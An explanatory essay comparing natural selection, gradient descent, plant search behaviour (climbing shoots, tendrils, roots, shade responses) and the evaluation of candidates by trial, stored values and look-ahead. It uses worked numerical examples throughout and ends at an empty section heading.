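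A population with a million births per generation might have two possible improvements available. One gives a 5 per cent advantage and arises once in a million births, or about once a generation. It has about a 9 per cent chance of surviving its early period, so a lasting copy appears about every 11 generations. The other gives a 10 per cent advantage and has about an 18 per cent chance of surviving, but it arises only once in 100 million births, or about once every 100 generations, so a lasting copy appears about every 570 generations. The population will usually get the weaker improvement first. If the two are incompatible, the stronger one may take a long time to replace it.

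Lineages also differ in how readily they produce useful heritable variation, a capacity known as evolvability. Sexual reproduction can combine two useful mutations that arose in different organisms, whereas in a lineage that only clones itself, both must arise in the same line of descent. A bacterium with faulty DNA repair produces more mutants of every kind, and most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. But if one of its descendants acquires a useful mutation, the gene for faulty repair can spread along with it.

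Sourbut describes this as a higher-level natural selection, which acts on lineages and changes settings such as the mutation rate. Such selection can improve the propose step, but a high mutation rate is harmful immediately, while its benefit may take many generations to appear. Sexual reproduction weakens this selection further because it separates the gene that raised the mutation rate from the useful mutations it helped produce.

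### One step of gradient descent

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. For a neural network, the function is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs, and the parameters are the strengths of its connections. Gradient descent calculates all these slopes at the network's present settings and changes every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The size of the change is the slope times a number called the learning rate. Backpropagation can calculate all the slopes with a few times the computation needed to evaluate the loss once, even if there are millions of parameters.

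Each step of gradient descent is a reaction, but a programmer can add a little deliberation by having the algorithm compare several step sizes before it moves. In the program that finds the square root of two, the gradient at x = 1 is −4, so learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 propose moving to 1.004, 1.04, 1.4 and 1.8. The loss at these points is about 0.98, 0.84, 0.002 and 1.54. A program that compared the four would move to 1.4, covering most of the distance to the root in one step. The comparison cannot correct a bad direction, because all four candidates lie on the line set by the gradient.

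The direction of a gradient descent step can be quite bad. For example, the loss 50x² + y²/2 forms a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at x = 0, y = 0. From x = 1, y = 10, the shortest way to the lowest point is mostly along the valley. But the slopes at that point are 100 in x and 10 in y, so gradient descent moves mostly across the valley, about 79 degrees away from the shortest way. It can still reach the lowest point over many steps, but a better rule for generating the candidate would be faster. Sourbut explains that moving straight downhill is a heuristic, and would be the best possible one only on a surface with the same slope everywhere.

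### A thousand random steps

In a network with 1,000 parameters, a short gradient step reduces the loss about ten times as much as the best of 1,000 random steps of the same length. Over a short distance, the reduction depends only on how far the step goes in the direction of steepest descent. A gradient step goes entirely in that direction, while a random step is almost always nearly at right angles to it. The random step's component in that direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 3.2 per cent of the step's length. The best of 1,000 random steps lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so it goes about 10 per cent of its length in the direction of steepest descent.

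A gradient step of the same length goes entirely in the direction of steepest improvement and gains about ten times as much, as long as the slope hardly changes over the step. The program would need to try roughly 10⁶⁴ random steps to find one that gains even half as much as the gradient step.

The number of dimensions accounts for most of this. With 10 parameters instead of 1,000, the best of 1,000 random steps would gain more than 80 per cent as much as the gradient step. A growing shoot searches in three dimensions, and mostly upwards, so its problem is far easier than that of a process that varies a whole genome.

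Random steps need only the result of each trial, while gradient descent needs a function that has slopes and a way to calculate them. If a network's score is simply whether it won or lost a game, a very small change to its parameters almost never changes the score, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. A program that tries larger random changes can still find one that turns a loss into a win. Natural selection doesn't need the derivative of an organism's number of offspring with respect to its DNA, which organisms have no way to calculate.

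### Does natural selection follow the gradient?

Sourbut has given a proof that a simplified form of natural selection also moves up a gradient on average. In his model, a genome is a point x in a continuous space, and a fixed function f measures how well suited it is to its environment. A parent divides into an exact copy and a mutant, x + m. One of the two becomes the next parent, and the mutant's chance of winning never falls as its advantage in f rises. If the copy wins, the process starts again, and a step is complete when a mutant wins. The probability that the winning mutation is m is then

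`P(m) = α × P_mutation(m) × P_selection(f(x + m) − f(x))`

where α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For very small mutations, the advantage f(x + m) − f(x) is the length of the mutation times the steepness of f times the cosine of the angle between m and the gradient. So the mutant's chance of winning depends only on the mutation's length and on that angle. Sourbut also assumes that mutations in every direction are equally likely, so every mutation that goes partly uphill and partly sideways has an equally likely counterpart that goes just as far uphill but the opposite way sideways. The two have the same chance of winning, so their sideways parts cancel on average. Because uphill mutants win more often than downhill ones, the average step points along the gradient.

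Suppose, for example, that only four mutations are possible, north, south, east and west, and that all are equally likely. If f rises towards the east, the mutant might beat the copy 60 per cent of the time when it lies to the east, 40 per cent when it lies to the west, and 50 per cent when it lies to the north or south. Of the mutations that win, 30 per cent are then eastward, 20 per cent westward, and 25 per cent each northward and southward. The average step is a tenth of a mutation's length to the east, although 70 per cent of steps go in another direction.

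The proof requires six assumptions, and Sourbut stresses that none of them is wholly true of real organisms:

- The function f stays the same over time.
- The genome is continuous and has a fixed number of dimensions.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population has only one or two members.
- Organisms do not exchange genes.

Sourbut tries to do without the last two. A large population works in the same way if each mutation either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next one arises. He also sketches a version in which many mutations spread at once through a population whose members exchange genes. It requires that the whole population eventually mixes, so no new species can form, and that mutations are too small to affect one another's chances.

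The first assumption is probably the most serious. Whether a trait is an advantage often depends on the rest of the population. When males are rare, for example, parents of sons tend to have more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as males become common. The population then has no fixed gradient to follow. Sourbut compares such cases with training methods in which programs compete against one another, and suggests that real natural selection might resemble gradient descent only locally. The assumption about directions also matters, because unequal mutation rates turn the average step away from the gradient and towards the more frequent mutations.

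### The dispute over the word "equivalent"

Sourbut called his result an equivalence between natural selection and stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the training data at each step, so the direction varies between steps. The critic nostalgebraist accepted that Sourbut's model behaves somewhat like gradient descent with noise added, but objected to the stronger claim of equivalence with stochastic gradient descent.

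Part of the objection concerns the noise. Two parameters can both have zero slope over the whole training set even though each individual example pushes them both up or both down. Stochastic gradient descent will then always move the two in the same direction. In Sourbut's model, mutations change them independently, and selection does not link them because neither affects f.

Nostalgebraist also objected to the step size. In plain gradient descent, a slope twice as steep produces a step twice as long, because the learning rate is constant. Sourbut's model specifies only that fitter mutants are never less likely to win, which leaves open how the average step depends on steepness. Nostalgebraist asked under what conditions, if any, the learning rate would be constant.

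Finally, nostalgebraist argued that the direction of the average step is unsurprising. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and over very small distances only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step could hardly point anywhere but along it. By such a loose standard, nearly every optimiser that does not use curvature would be equivalent to gradient descent. The differences between optimisers matter in practice, since some train much faster than others or find different solutions.

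Sourbut replied that competition between organisms is itself a kind of sampling, because an organism's success in the particular environments it meets is a noisy estimate of how well suited it is in general. If the same environments favoured changes in two traits together, the noise would be correlated, as in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). He also pointed out that practical training methods often change the step size, yet people still treat them as relatives of gradient descent. He later acknowledged that he had not shown the noise to be equivalent, and that "SGD" without qualification might mislead.

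The reply about sampling only partly succeeds. Variable environments would introduce some correlation, but mutations would still add uncorrelated noise, so nostalgebraist's two parameters would not always move together. Nostalgebraist is right that "equivalent" is too strong, but these criticisms do not refute Sourbut's proof, which establishes the direction of the average step under its assumptions.

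### When the learning rate is constant

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) gives one answer to the question about the learning rate. It analyses a way of training a neural network by mutation. The program adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter at once. If the loss falls or stays the same, the program keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, the program keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old parameters. A larger β makes the program less likely to keep a mutation that raises the loss.

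For small enough mutations, the average change per attempt is

`−(βσ²/2) × gradient of the loss`

which is gradient descent with a constant learning rate of βσ²/2. The reason is fairly simple. Every mutation has an equally likely opposite, and if the program kept both, they would cancel on average. But it rejects the one that raises the loss with a probability of about β times the rise, which leaves a small surplus of mutations that lower it. The surplus is proportional to the slope, so a slope twice as steep produces twice the average movement.

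With σ = 0.01 and β = 10, for example, the learning rate is 0.0005. If one parameter has a slope of 2 and the others are flat, that parameter moves by an average of 0.001 per attempt, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The noise is ten times as large as the trend, but it partly cancels over time. After 1,000 attempts on an unchanging slope, the trend has moved the parameter by 1 and the noise by about 0.3.

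If the program never accepts a higher loss, the average movement is instead σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, in the direction of steepest descent, however steep the slope is. Whether the learning rate is constant therefore depends on the rule for accepting mutations.

Under the strict rule, the program can also try the 1,000 random mutations in turn, building on each one it accepts. With 1,000 parameters, a mutation is about 32σ long, so an average movement of 0.4σ is 1.3 per cent of its length. Over 1,000 trials, the program advances by about 12.6 mutation lengths, compared with a tenth of a length for the best of 1,000 mutations tried from the same place. It also moves sideways by about 22 lengths, so the mutations have to be small enough for the slope to stay roughly the same over that distance. A thousand gradient steps of the same length would advance it by 1,000 lengths.

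Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a 90-parameter network that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. They got a similar result by averaging 100 runs of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The match worsened as the mutations became larger and eventually disappeared, although mutation can still train a network when it doesn't imitate gradient descent. With a looser rule (β = 1,000), single runs looked little like the gradient path, but their average still approximated it.

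The averages took a lot of computation: in the 90-parameter test, one step of gradient descent corresponded to 10,000 attempted mutations, ten in each of 1,000 runs. The theoretical noise is also the same in every direction, unlike the noise from sampling training data, so the result does not answer nostalgebraist's first objection. The result covers a single network with no population, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) present another equivalence in the limit, between evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent.

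In Sourbut's terms, the mutation program deliberates, because at every step it has two candidates, the present network and the mutant, and keeps one. Gradient descent only reacts, yet the two have the same average path when mutations are small. The average path alone therefore does not show whether a system compares alternatives.

### One equation for many processes

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and writes natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods in one form:

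`Δθ̄ = M f + b + ξ`

Here Δθ̄ is the change in the average value of the traits or parameters. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The metric, M, determines how far the system moves in response to that force. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as momentum in machine learning, where part of the previous movement carries over into the next. The last term, ξ, is random noise with an average of zero.

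Frank derives the law from the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average across a population into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the trait itself. The first part equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, with fitness measured relative to the population's average. By the definition of a regression slope, that covariance is the trait's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. In a population, M is therefore the trait's variance and f is the slope.

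For the variant with a 5 per cent advantage, let the trait be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, so that its average is the variant's frequency. When half the population carries the variant, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is about 0.049, so the frequency rises by their product, about 1.2 percentage points, in one generation. At 1 per cent, the slope is almost the same but the variance is only 0.0099, so the rise is about 0.05 percentage points. The variant spreads slowly at first because there is little variation for selection to act on.

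With several traits, M also includes how they vary together. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and selection pushes the first with a force of 0.1 but does not act directly on the second. The first trait's average rises by 0.1 and the second's by 0.08, because organisms with more of one tend to have more of the other. A population cannot move in a direction in which it has no variation, however strong the selection. The candidates that mutation and inheritance supply therefore affect both the speed and the direction of evolution.

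Other methods set M differently. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate, while Newton's method divides each one by the curvature in its direction. In the narrow valley, the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it, so Newton's method turns the slopes of 100 and 10 into movements of 1 and 10 and reaches the lowest point in one step. Like gradient descent, it proposes only one candidate, but a much better one.

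Frank states that the law is not an empirical hypothesis, and at one stage calls it "simply a notational partition" of change. It is useful because it makes methods from different fields easier to compare. It cannot show whether a system compares alternatives, because the equation describes only the change in the average. Frank notes that once the terms on the right are fixed, further information about the frequencies of the variants makes no difference to that change. A population of thousands of variants and a program with a single set of parameters can therefore satisfy the same equation with the same numbers. In the population, M and f summarise differences among organisms that exist and reproduce at different rates, whereas a program running Newton's method calculates both from derivatives at one point.

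A similar problem affects Arthur's broader claim that stochastic gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection without a population. He requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some states persist longer than others, and that the variation stay below the error threshold. In stochastic gradient descent, the random variation comes from sampling the training data. A program that used all the data at every step would lack this variation and fail the first condition, even though it might follow almost the same path. Arthur's classification therefore depends on the noise rather than on the number of candidates, which Sourbut uses.

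The difference in mechanism can have large practical effects. A population of identical clones cannot respond to selection until mutation introduces variation, but gradient descent can move immediately from a single point if the function has a slope there.

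## Searching by growth: climbing plants and roots

A climbing plant finds a support by moving its growing tips through the air. Like natural selection, this search produces variations and builds on those that work, but it gets results within days. Sourbut regards such plants as weakly deliberative. Others explain the same behaviour as a set of reactions, and experiments with supports, competitors and soil nutrients have only partly settled the question.

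### From sweep to grip

A young hop shoot bends to one side as it grows, and the bend moves slowly round the stem, so the tip points in every direction in turn. Botanists now call this movement circumnutation. Darwin, in *The Movement and Habits of Climbing Plants*, first published in 1865, found that the hop averaged 2 hours 8 minutes per revolution in hot weather. A 31-inch shoot of another climber, *Ceropegia*, took between five and seven hours per revolution, and its tip traced a circle more than five feet across. Darwin supposed that the cells along one side of a stem grow faster than the rest, bending the stem away from that side, and that the zone of faster growth moves round the stem. One section of hop stem made 37 revolutions in five days and then stopped for good, but by then the younger sections above it were revolving.

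When the shoot of a twining plant like the hop meets a pole, the pole stops it at the point of contact, but the free end keeps revolving. This brings a higher point against the pole, which stops that point too, and so the shoot winds round the pole without the stem needing a sense of touch.

Peas and passion flowers have tendrils, which are modified leaves or flower stalks that coil when they touch something. *Image-based Morphological Characterization of Filamentous Biological Structures with Non-constant Curvature Shape Feature* (2025) describes filming passion-flower tendrils, 15 to 24 centimetres long, as they curled after contact. Fifteen minutes of video covered the whole movement, whereas a hop shoot takes about two hours to complete one revolution. A pea plant repeats its search as it grows. According to *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants* (2024), the first two leaves grow mainly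 upwards and have few or no tendrils, while later leaves have tendrils and sweep more widely. Plants without a support eventually stopped searching and collapsed.

In Sourbut's terms, the sweep proposes positions, contact and light promote some of them, and coiling and further growth are the act step. These steps are hard to separate in the hop, because the pole that stops the shoot also makes it wind. The hop also can't select among poles by sweeping. It winds around the first one it hits, much as Newell and Simon's generate-and-test program accepts the first solution that passes. Growth allows more weighing of candidates, since a plant with several shoots can put more growth into those that have reached a support and good light, which would be reweighting.

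### Moss and tendrils

Moss also climbs trees, spreading to nearby spots more or less at random and persisting where conditions suit it. It searches the same two or three dimensions as a climbing plant, but much more slowly. Sourbut thinks the propose step may account for most of the difference. A climbing shoot grows mainly upwards, follows light, and tends to keep its heading, which acts as a simple memory and stops it from doubling back.

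Keeping a heading can greatly increase the distance covered. A process that moves one centimetre at a time in random directions is typically about 10 centimetres from its starting point after 100 steps, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A shoot that grows straight covers 100 centimetres in the same number of steps, while the random process would need about 10,000 to get that far. This comparison exaggerates moss's disadvantage, since moss spreads from many points at once and survives better in some than in others. Mosses and vines also build tissue at different rates, so slow climbing does not prove that moss wastes more trials. Sourbut gives no measurements, and he is unsure whether tendrils also have the better promote step.

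The most useful bias depends on what the plant needs to find. *Plants* (Calvo Garzón and Keijzer, 2011) describes climbers that grow towards darkness, which leads them to tree trunks. Light also affects the sweep less than Darwin first thought. He reported that shoots revolve faster towards the light, but later withdrew the claim because he had made too few observations.

### Sunflowers in a row

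Sunflowers do not climb, but their stems also sway as they grow. In each of 12 experiments reported in *Noisy circumnutations facilitate self-organized shade avoidance in sunflowers*, Nguyen, Dromi and colleagues (2022) placed five young plants close together in a row and filmed them for a week or more. The plants generally leaned away from their neighbours, and in one row, which became a zigzag, the average distance between adjacent plants grew by 22 per cent.

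To find out whether the swaying helps, the researchers first tracked sunflowers that stood alone. The movements over successive 36-minute intervals were uncorrelated, and the largest were almost a thousand times the size of the smallest. The researchers then simulated a row of growing discs that took random steps of these sizes and pushed one another away when they overlapped. The push represented the plants' tendency to grow away from shade.

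With very small random steps, the discs stayed in line, because a disc's neighbours pushed it equally hard from both sides. With very large steps, random movement overwhelmed the pushes. The discs shaded one another least when the steps were of intermediate size, and the steps measured in real sunflowers fell within that range. A random step out of the line breaks the balance between the neighbours' pushes, and they then push the disc further out. In this model, random movement brings discs to positions that the response to shade alone would never have produced.

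The evidence that swaying helps comes from the simulation, in which the researchers set the strength of the push to reproduce the observed spacing. They did not measure the drawbacks of swaying for a plant. The row settles into a good arrangement without any plant comparing arrangements, so this is better evidence of optimisation in Flint's sense than of deliberation by a sunflower.

### Choosing a support or a host

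*Decision-Making Underlying Support-Searching in Pea Plants* (2023) reports an experiment that offered nine pea plants a thin support and a thick one. Eight grew towards the thin one, starting while they were still too small to reach either. The ninth tried to cling to the thick one and fell. If each plant had been equally likely to go either way, at least eight would have gone to the thin support only about 2 per cent of the time. The preference is therefore probably real, but a plant that simply responds more strongly to thin supports would behave the same way.

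How a pea detects a support beyond its reach is unclear. *When two become one* (2025) raises the possibility that the roots touch the underground part of a support first and so enable the tendrils to grasp it, but the study did not establish whether roots or tendrils make contact first. *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect pea plants movement and shape* (2025) put unequal numbers of supports on the two sides of a plant and interpreted the response as possible evidence that peas discriminate quantities. But several supports may also give off a stronger signal than one, and a plant could follow that signal without registering how many supports there are. Both experiments used the same single variety of pea, and both papers note that other varieties may behave differently.

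*Temporal dynamics of plant movement under task constraints* (2026) measures the time from a tendril's first movement to its first contact. It suggests that a harder task may take longer because the tendril makes more sweeps, which are also wider and slower. If so, a pea generates more candidates when a support is harder to reach.

Dodder (*Cuscuta*), a parasitic climber, has to find a living host quickly. Its seeds are about a millimetre across and cannot feed a seedling for more than a week, according to *Cuscuta species* (2022). In an experiment described in *Parasitic plants of the genus Cuscuta* (2015), three airborne compounds from tomato plants attracted *C. pentagona* seedlings. Such a signal improves the propose step because the seedling doesn't have to search all directions equally. The test on contact can be much cruder. A related species, *C. reflexa*, winds round sticks of wood,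 metal or plastic as it would a stem, and even starts to form the organs that penetrate a host.

Researchers have repeatedly reported that dodder favours more nutritious hosts, but *One organ to infect them all* (2024) notes that it is still unclear what attracts the parasite. The evidence it cites that airborne compounds guide growth comes from one study, and *The plant vampire diaries* (2023) says that nobody had shown this ability in other dodder species. Attraction to tomato would not show that a seedling compares two hosts, since it could be following a single scent.

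### Three responses to shade

*Potentilla reptans*, a plant that spreads by runners, can respond to shade in three ways. It can grow more upright to overtop its neighbours, make leaves with more area for their weight, or send its runners further sideways. Gruntman, Groß and colleagues (2017), in *Decision-making in plants under competition*, tested whether the plant matches its response to the competition it faces. They surrounded 80 plants, four from each of 20 genotypes, with strips of plastic. Green strips, either 15 or 50 centimetres tall, imitated the shade of leaves. The researchers used only green strips to simulate dense competition, and alternated green strips with clear ones to simulate sparse competition.

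After nine weeks, the plants were most upright among short, dense strips, where growing upwards soon leads to better light. Leaf area for a given weight was highest among tall, dense strips, where the plants could not easily reach better light by growing in any direction. Plants among tall, sparse strips tended to have longer runners, but this result was weak. Taller strips increased total runner length (p = 0.049), density had no clear effect, and a second analysis found no effect of height or density.

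Gruntman and colleagues conclude that the plant can "choose" the response that suits its competitors. But the light differed between the groups. The ratio of red to far-red light, which plants use to detect neighbours, increased with height only among the short, dense strips. Among the tall, dense strips, the light was uniformly poor. The two strongest results could therefore come from two fixed rules, one that makes the plant grow upright where light improves with height and another that broadens its leaves in dim light.

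If the plant switches between strategies, dense competition should make it grow more upright mainly when its competitors are short. The experiment gave no clear evidence that the effect of density on uprightness depended on the competitors' height (p = 0.21), but with about 20 plants in each group, it may have been too small to detect this.

The leaf stalks were longer in both dense groups, including the one where the plants did not become especially upright, which may point to something closer to a trial. Gruntman and colleagues suggest that the plants may lengthen their stalks at first, then stop if the light doesn't improve. The researchers measured the stalks only at the end, so they could not tell whether this had happened.

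### Roots in different soils

A plant can also divide its root growth between patches of soil. Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, gave roots of the same pea plant different nutrient supplies. The plants grew more root in richer patches. They also grew more root where nutrients were increasing, even when their other roots were in richer patches. The researchers suggest that this lets the plant respond to anticipated supplies. But the plant wouldn't need a forecast to do this, since a root could respond to the change in concentration over time, as *E. coli* does.

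Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, split the roots of pea plants between a constant and a variable supply of nutrients, so that each plant could favour either one. The plants favoured the variable supply when the average level was low and the constant one when it was high. Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed for animals, predicts this pattern. If a plant needs 4 units to survive, a constant supply of 3 will kill it, while a supply that may be 1 or 5 gives it a chance. If the constant supply is 6, the plant will survive, and a variable supply only adds the risk of getting less than 4.

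Dener and colleagues point out that the plants may not have evolved this response to deal with risk. It could result from root growth that is not proportional to nitrogen supply. Suppose a root grows 0, 1 and 4 centimetres at supplies of 0, 1 and 2 units, and 10, 12 and 13 centimetres at supplies of 6, 8 and 10. A supply that alternates between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2 centimetres of growth, while a constant supply of 1 produces 1. A supply that alternates between 6 and 10 produces an average of 11.5 centimetres, while a constant supply of 8 produces 12. Each root responds only to its own supply, but the plant appears to seek risk when nitrogen is scarce and avoid it when nitrogen is plentiful.

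### Does the plant compare anything?

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski likens plants to very complex thermostats with no apparent explicit target. This is compatible with part of Sourbut's view, because a system can have several candidates without representing a target, as natural selection does. The remaining disagreement depends largely on the timescale considered. Over one minute, a hop tip has one position and one direction of growth, so it only reacts. Over one revolution, it tries many directions, though it keeps no record of those where it found no support. Over several weeks, a plant with a dozen shoots can extend some much further than others.

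A longer time window includes more candidates, but the plant may still not compare them. Suppose two shoots receive 5 and 3 units of light. If each grows a centimetre a week for every unit it receives, they grow 5 and 3 centimetres in a week. They would grow the same amounts if the plant divided a fixed 8 centimetres of growth between them in proportion to their light. But if a gap in the leaves above raises the second shoot's light to 15, independent shoots grow 5 and 15 centimetres, while shoots that share the fixed 8 centimetres grow 2 and 6.

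An experimenter could test roots in the same way, by enriching one pot and checking whether growth slows in the other. Dener and colleagues note that nitrogen acts on the whole plant as well as locally, so the roots may not be fully independent. Sharing a budget is still a weak form of comparison, since opening one tap also reduces the flow from another on the same pipe. Sourbut's definition includes a plant that shifts growth between shoots in this way, but Hubinger and colleagues would also require an internal search guided by a stored objective.

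The wider dispute over plant decision-making is also about whether plants are cognitive. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer argue that they are, in a minimal sense. They acknowledge that many scientists objected to the name "plant neurobiology", and that the field's society, founded in 2005, dropped it. One of their examples is a root that meets an obstacle, grows sideways along it and periodically tries to grow downwards again. They compare the root to a simple robot that follows a wall by veering towards it and turning away at each bump. The comparison is apt, but it supports the critics, because the robot follows the wall without weighing alternatives.

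Severino (2021), in *Plants make smart decisions in complex environments*, argues that decisions, unlike ordinary physiological responses, can differ between plants under apparently equal conditions. Severino's example is 48 castor plants in one field, which were 3 to 18 centimetres tall ten days after emerging and yielded 2 to 75.7 grams of seed each at harvest. But small differences in soil, seed quality and early shading could also produce this variation. Treating such variation as a sign of decisions would also imply that an erratic thermostat makes more decisions than a reliable one.

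Severino also reports that critics doubt plants do anything beyond biochemical reactions from which they cannot deviate. A biochemical system could still deliberate, since brains are biochemical too. The critics have a stronger case where a fixed response to each signal is enough to explain the behaviour, as it may be in most of these experiments.

Biologists have separate criteria for search. Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues (2012), in *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, could not agree on a one-sentence definition, so they listed its main components: a goal (meaning a biological function), uncertainty about where it is, a way of varying position that helps to find it, and often a stopping rule. They doubt that a mechanical thermostat faces enough uncertainty to qualify and hesitate to include genetic evolution because it has no searcher and no well-defined goal.

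The hop has all four components if contact with a pole counts as its stopping rule. It doesn't need to perceive the pole from a distance. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a monster hunting a princess in a dark room, which can only move in preset directions until it bumps into her. A hop can therefore search without deliberating, although they also expect a search to take several steps, with earlier ones informing later ones, and an empty sweep gives the hop little or no information for the next. They don't count a single choice between options as search, so if *Potentilla* weighs its three responses and settles on one in a single step, it deliberates without searching.

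## Evaluating candidates: trial, stored estimates and look-ahead

A hop shoot can detect a pole in a certain position only by growing into it. Animals and programs often have two other ways to score a candidate. They can recall how the same choice turned out before, or use a world model to predict its outcome. Trial, recall and prediction require different resources and fail in different circumstances, so many systems combine them.

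The animal choosing between the stream, the ridge and the wood can score them by trial, walking each route and seeing what it gets. A trial takes account of everything that affects the result, including things the animal cannot perceive. But each trial takes a whole trip, a fall from the ridge would prevent any further trials, and a single result may be luck. Suppose the ridge is worth 5 on average and the wood 3, with a standard deviation of 4 between trips on each route. After one trip along each, the wood will look better than the ridge about 36 per cent of the time. After 16 trips along each, this falls to about 8 per cent.

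Recalling a stored value takes almost no time, but the animal has no value for a route it has never taken, and an old value can be out of date. Prediction works for new routes and lets the animal discover that the ridge is dangerous without falling off it. But it takes more time and memory, and errors in the model cause errors in the scores.

### Searching a pile of rocks

Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. With a balance, they can take each rock in turn, throw it away if it outweighs the reference, and otherwise compare it with the heaviest rock kept so far and keep the heavier. If the rocks weigh 3, 8, 5, 9 and 6 kilograms and the reference weighs 7, they keep the 3, throw away the 8, replace the 3 with the 5, throw away the 9, and finish with the 6. Alternatively, they can weigh every rock on a scale, enter the weights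 in a spreadsheet, and go through the same steps with the numbers. They then have to find the rock in the pile that matches the chosen entry.

The algorithm is the same in both cases, but with the balance it searches the world and with the spreadsheet it searches a model. An advantage of the model is that people can build it before they know the reference weight, or even what the task will be. They can also reuse it to find the heaviest rock, or a set of rocks that weighs 20 kilograms in total.

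This can save a lot of work. With 1,000 rocks and only a balance, a direct search takes up to 1,999 comparisons for every new reference weight. Listing the rocks in order of weight takes up to about 9,000 comparisons with an efficient sorting method, but each search then takes at most 10. If every direct search takes the maximum number of comparisons, making and using the list takes fewer comparisons in total by the fifth search.

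The model also adds sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a weight, or a label may fall off a rock, whereas the direct search depends only on the balance. A model is also limited to what its maker chose to record, so a spreadsheet of weights does not help find the most beautiful rock.

This distinction matters in practice because a spreadsheet entry can fail to match its rock, and because a model makes it possible to evaluate a dangerous action without taking it. But a model is also part of the world. Searching a spreadsheet is a physical process, and the two methods differ only in where the information is stored. Some cases fall in between. If someone lays the rocks out in order of weight, the row is both the pile and an index to it.

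Searching in the world also differs from control in Demski's sense. Natural selection, his obvious case of selection, compares real organisms. Engineers often alternate between searching in a simulation and searching in the world. They may simulate a hundred designs, build the best two, and use the test results to correct the simulation.

### A maze in which one reward changes

A stored action value, usually written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total reward a system will get if it takes action a in situation s. The simplest estimate is an average of results, which Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, use to score moves in simulated games:

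`Q(s, a) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N`

N is the number of times the system has taken action a in situation s, and each z is the result on one of those occasions. If the ridge yielded 4, 7 and 4 on three trips, its stored value is the average, 5, which doesn't record why the second trip went better.

A one-step look-ahead value comes from a model instead:

`Q_look(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × V(s′)`

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward the model predicts, s′ is the situation it predicts next, and V(s′) is an estimate of the reward still to come from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the action could lead to several situations, the system averages over them, weighted by their probabilities. To look further ahead, it replaces V(s′) with the best look-ahead value available at s′, and it can repeat this for any number of steps.

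Suppose an animal enters a maze and can turn left to junction A or right to junction B. At A, the left box holds 6 units of food and the right box holds 1. At B, the left box holds 2 and the right box holds 5. Future food is not discounted. After many trips, the animal's stored values for the first turn are 6 for left and 5 for right, so it turns left. An experimenter then reduces the food in the left box at A from 6 to 3 and puts the animal in that box, so that it finds the smaller meal without walking through the maze.

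If the animal looks two steps ahead, it turns right on its next trip, because its model now predicts at most 3 units on the left and 5 on the right. An animal that relies on stored values still has 6 for left and 5 for right, because it has not made either turn since the change, so it turns left and gets 3 units.

How quickly the stored values recover depends on how the animal updates them. A common shortcut is bootstrapping, which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe as using the stored values of later situations to stand in for the actual long-term rewards. Suppose the animal moves each value halfway towards the new evidence, and its evidence about the first turn is the best stored value at the junction it reaches:

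- On the first trip, the best value at A is still 6, so the value of the first left turn stays at 6. The animal then finds 3 units in the box, and the value of that box falls to 4.5.
- On the second trip, the value of the first turn falls to 5.25 and the value of the box to 3.75.
- On the third trip, the value of the first turn falls to 4.5, which is below the 5 for turning right.

The animal turns right on the fourth trip, after three trips that each yielded 2 units less than they could have. If it had used each trip's total reward to update the value of the first turn, that value would have fallen to 4.5 after one trip.

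Looking ahead only one step would not have helped, because the animal would have predicted that a left turn leads to A and then used the old stored value of 6 for A. It could also update its stored values while resting, by going through the maze in its model, and so lower the value of the first left turn to 3 before the next trip.

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise called the successor representation. The system stores how often it expects to visit each later situation after an action, and multiplies those figures by the current rewards. In the maze, the animal would have stored that a left turn leads to the box that used to hold 6. Once it knew that the box held only 3, the score for turning left would fall to 3 without any search. But if the left box at B rose from 2 to 9, the animal would still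 have stored that a right turn leads to the box with 5, so it would miss the improvement that a two-step look-ahead would find.

Look-ahead can be less accurate than stored estimates, because errors can build up from one step to the next. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time. As part of a theory of how brains choose between habit and planning, Daw and colleagues simulated look-ahead and stored values on a task in which a rat presses a lever and then collects food from a tray. Early in training, look-ahead gave the more certain estimates, because each new experience immediately affected the predictions for every action. After long training, the stored value became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while look-ahead remained more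 certain for going to the tray. This reversal depends on their assumption that every step of search adds some error.

### A million sequences

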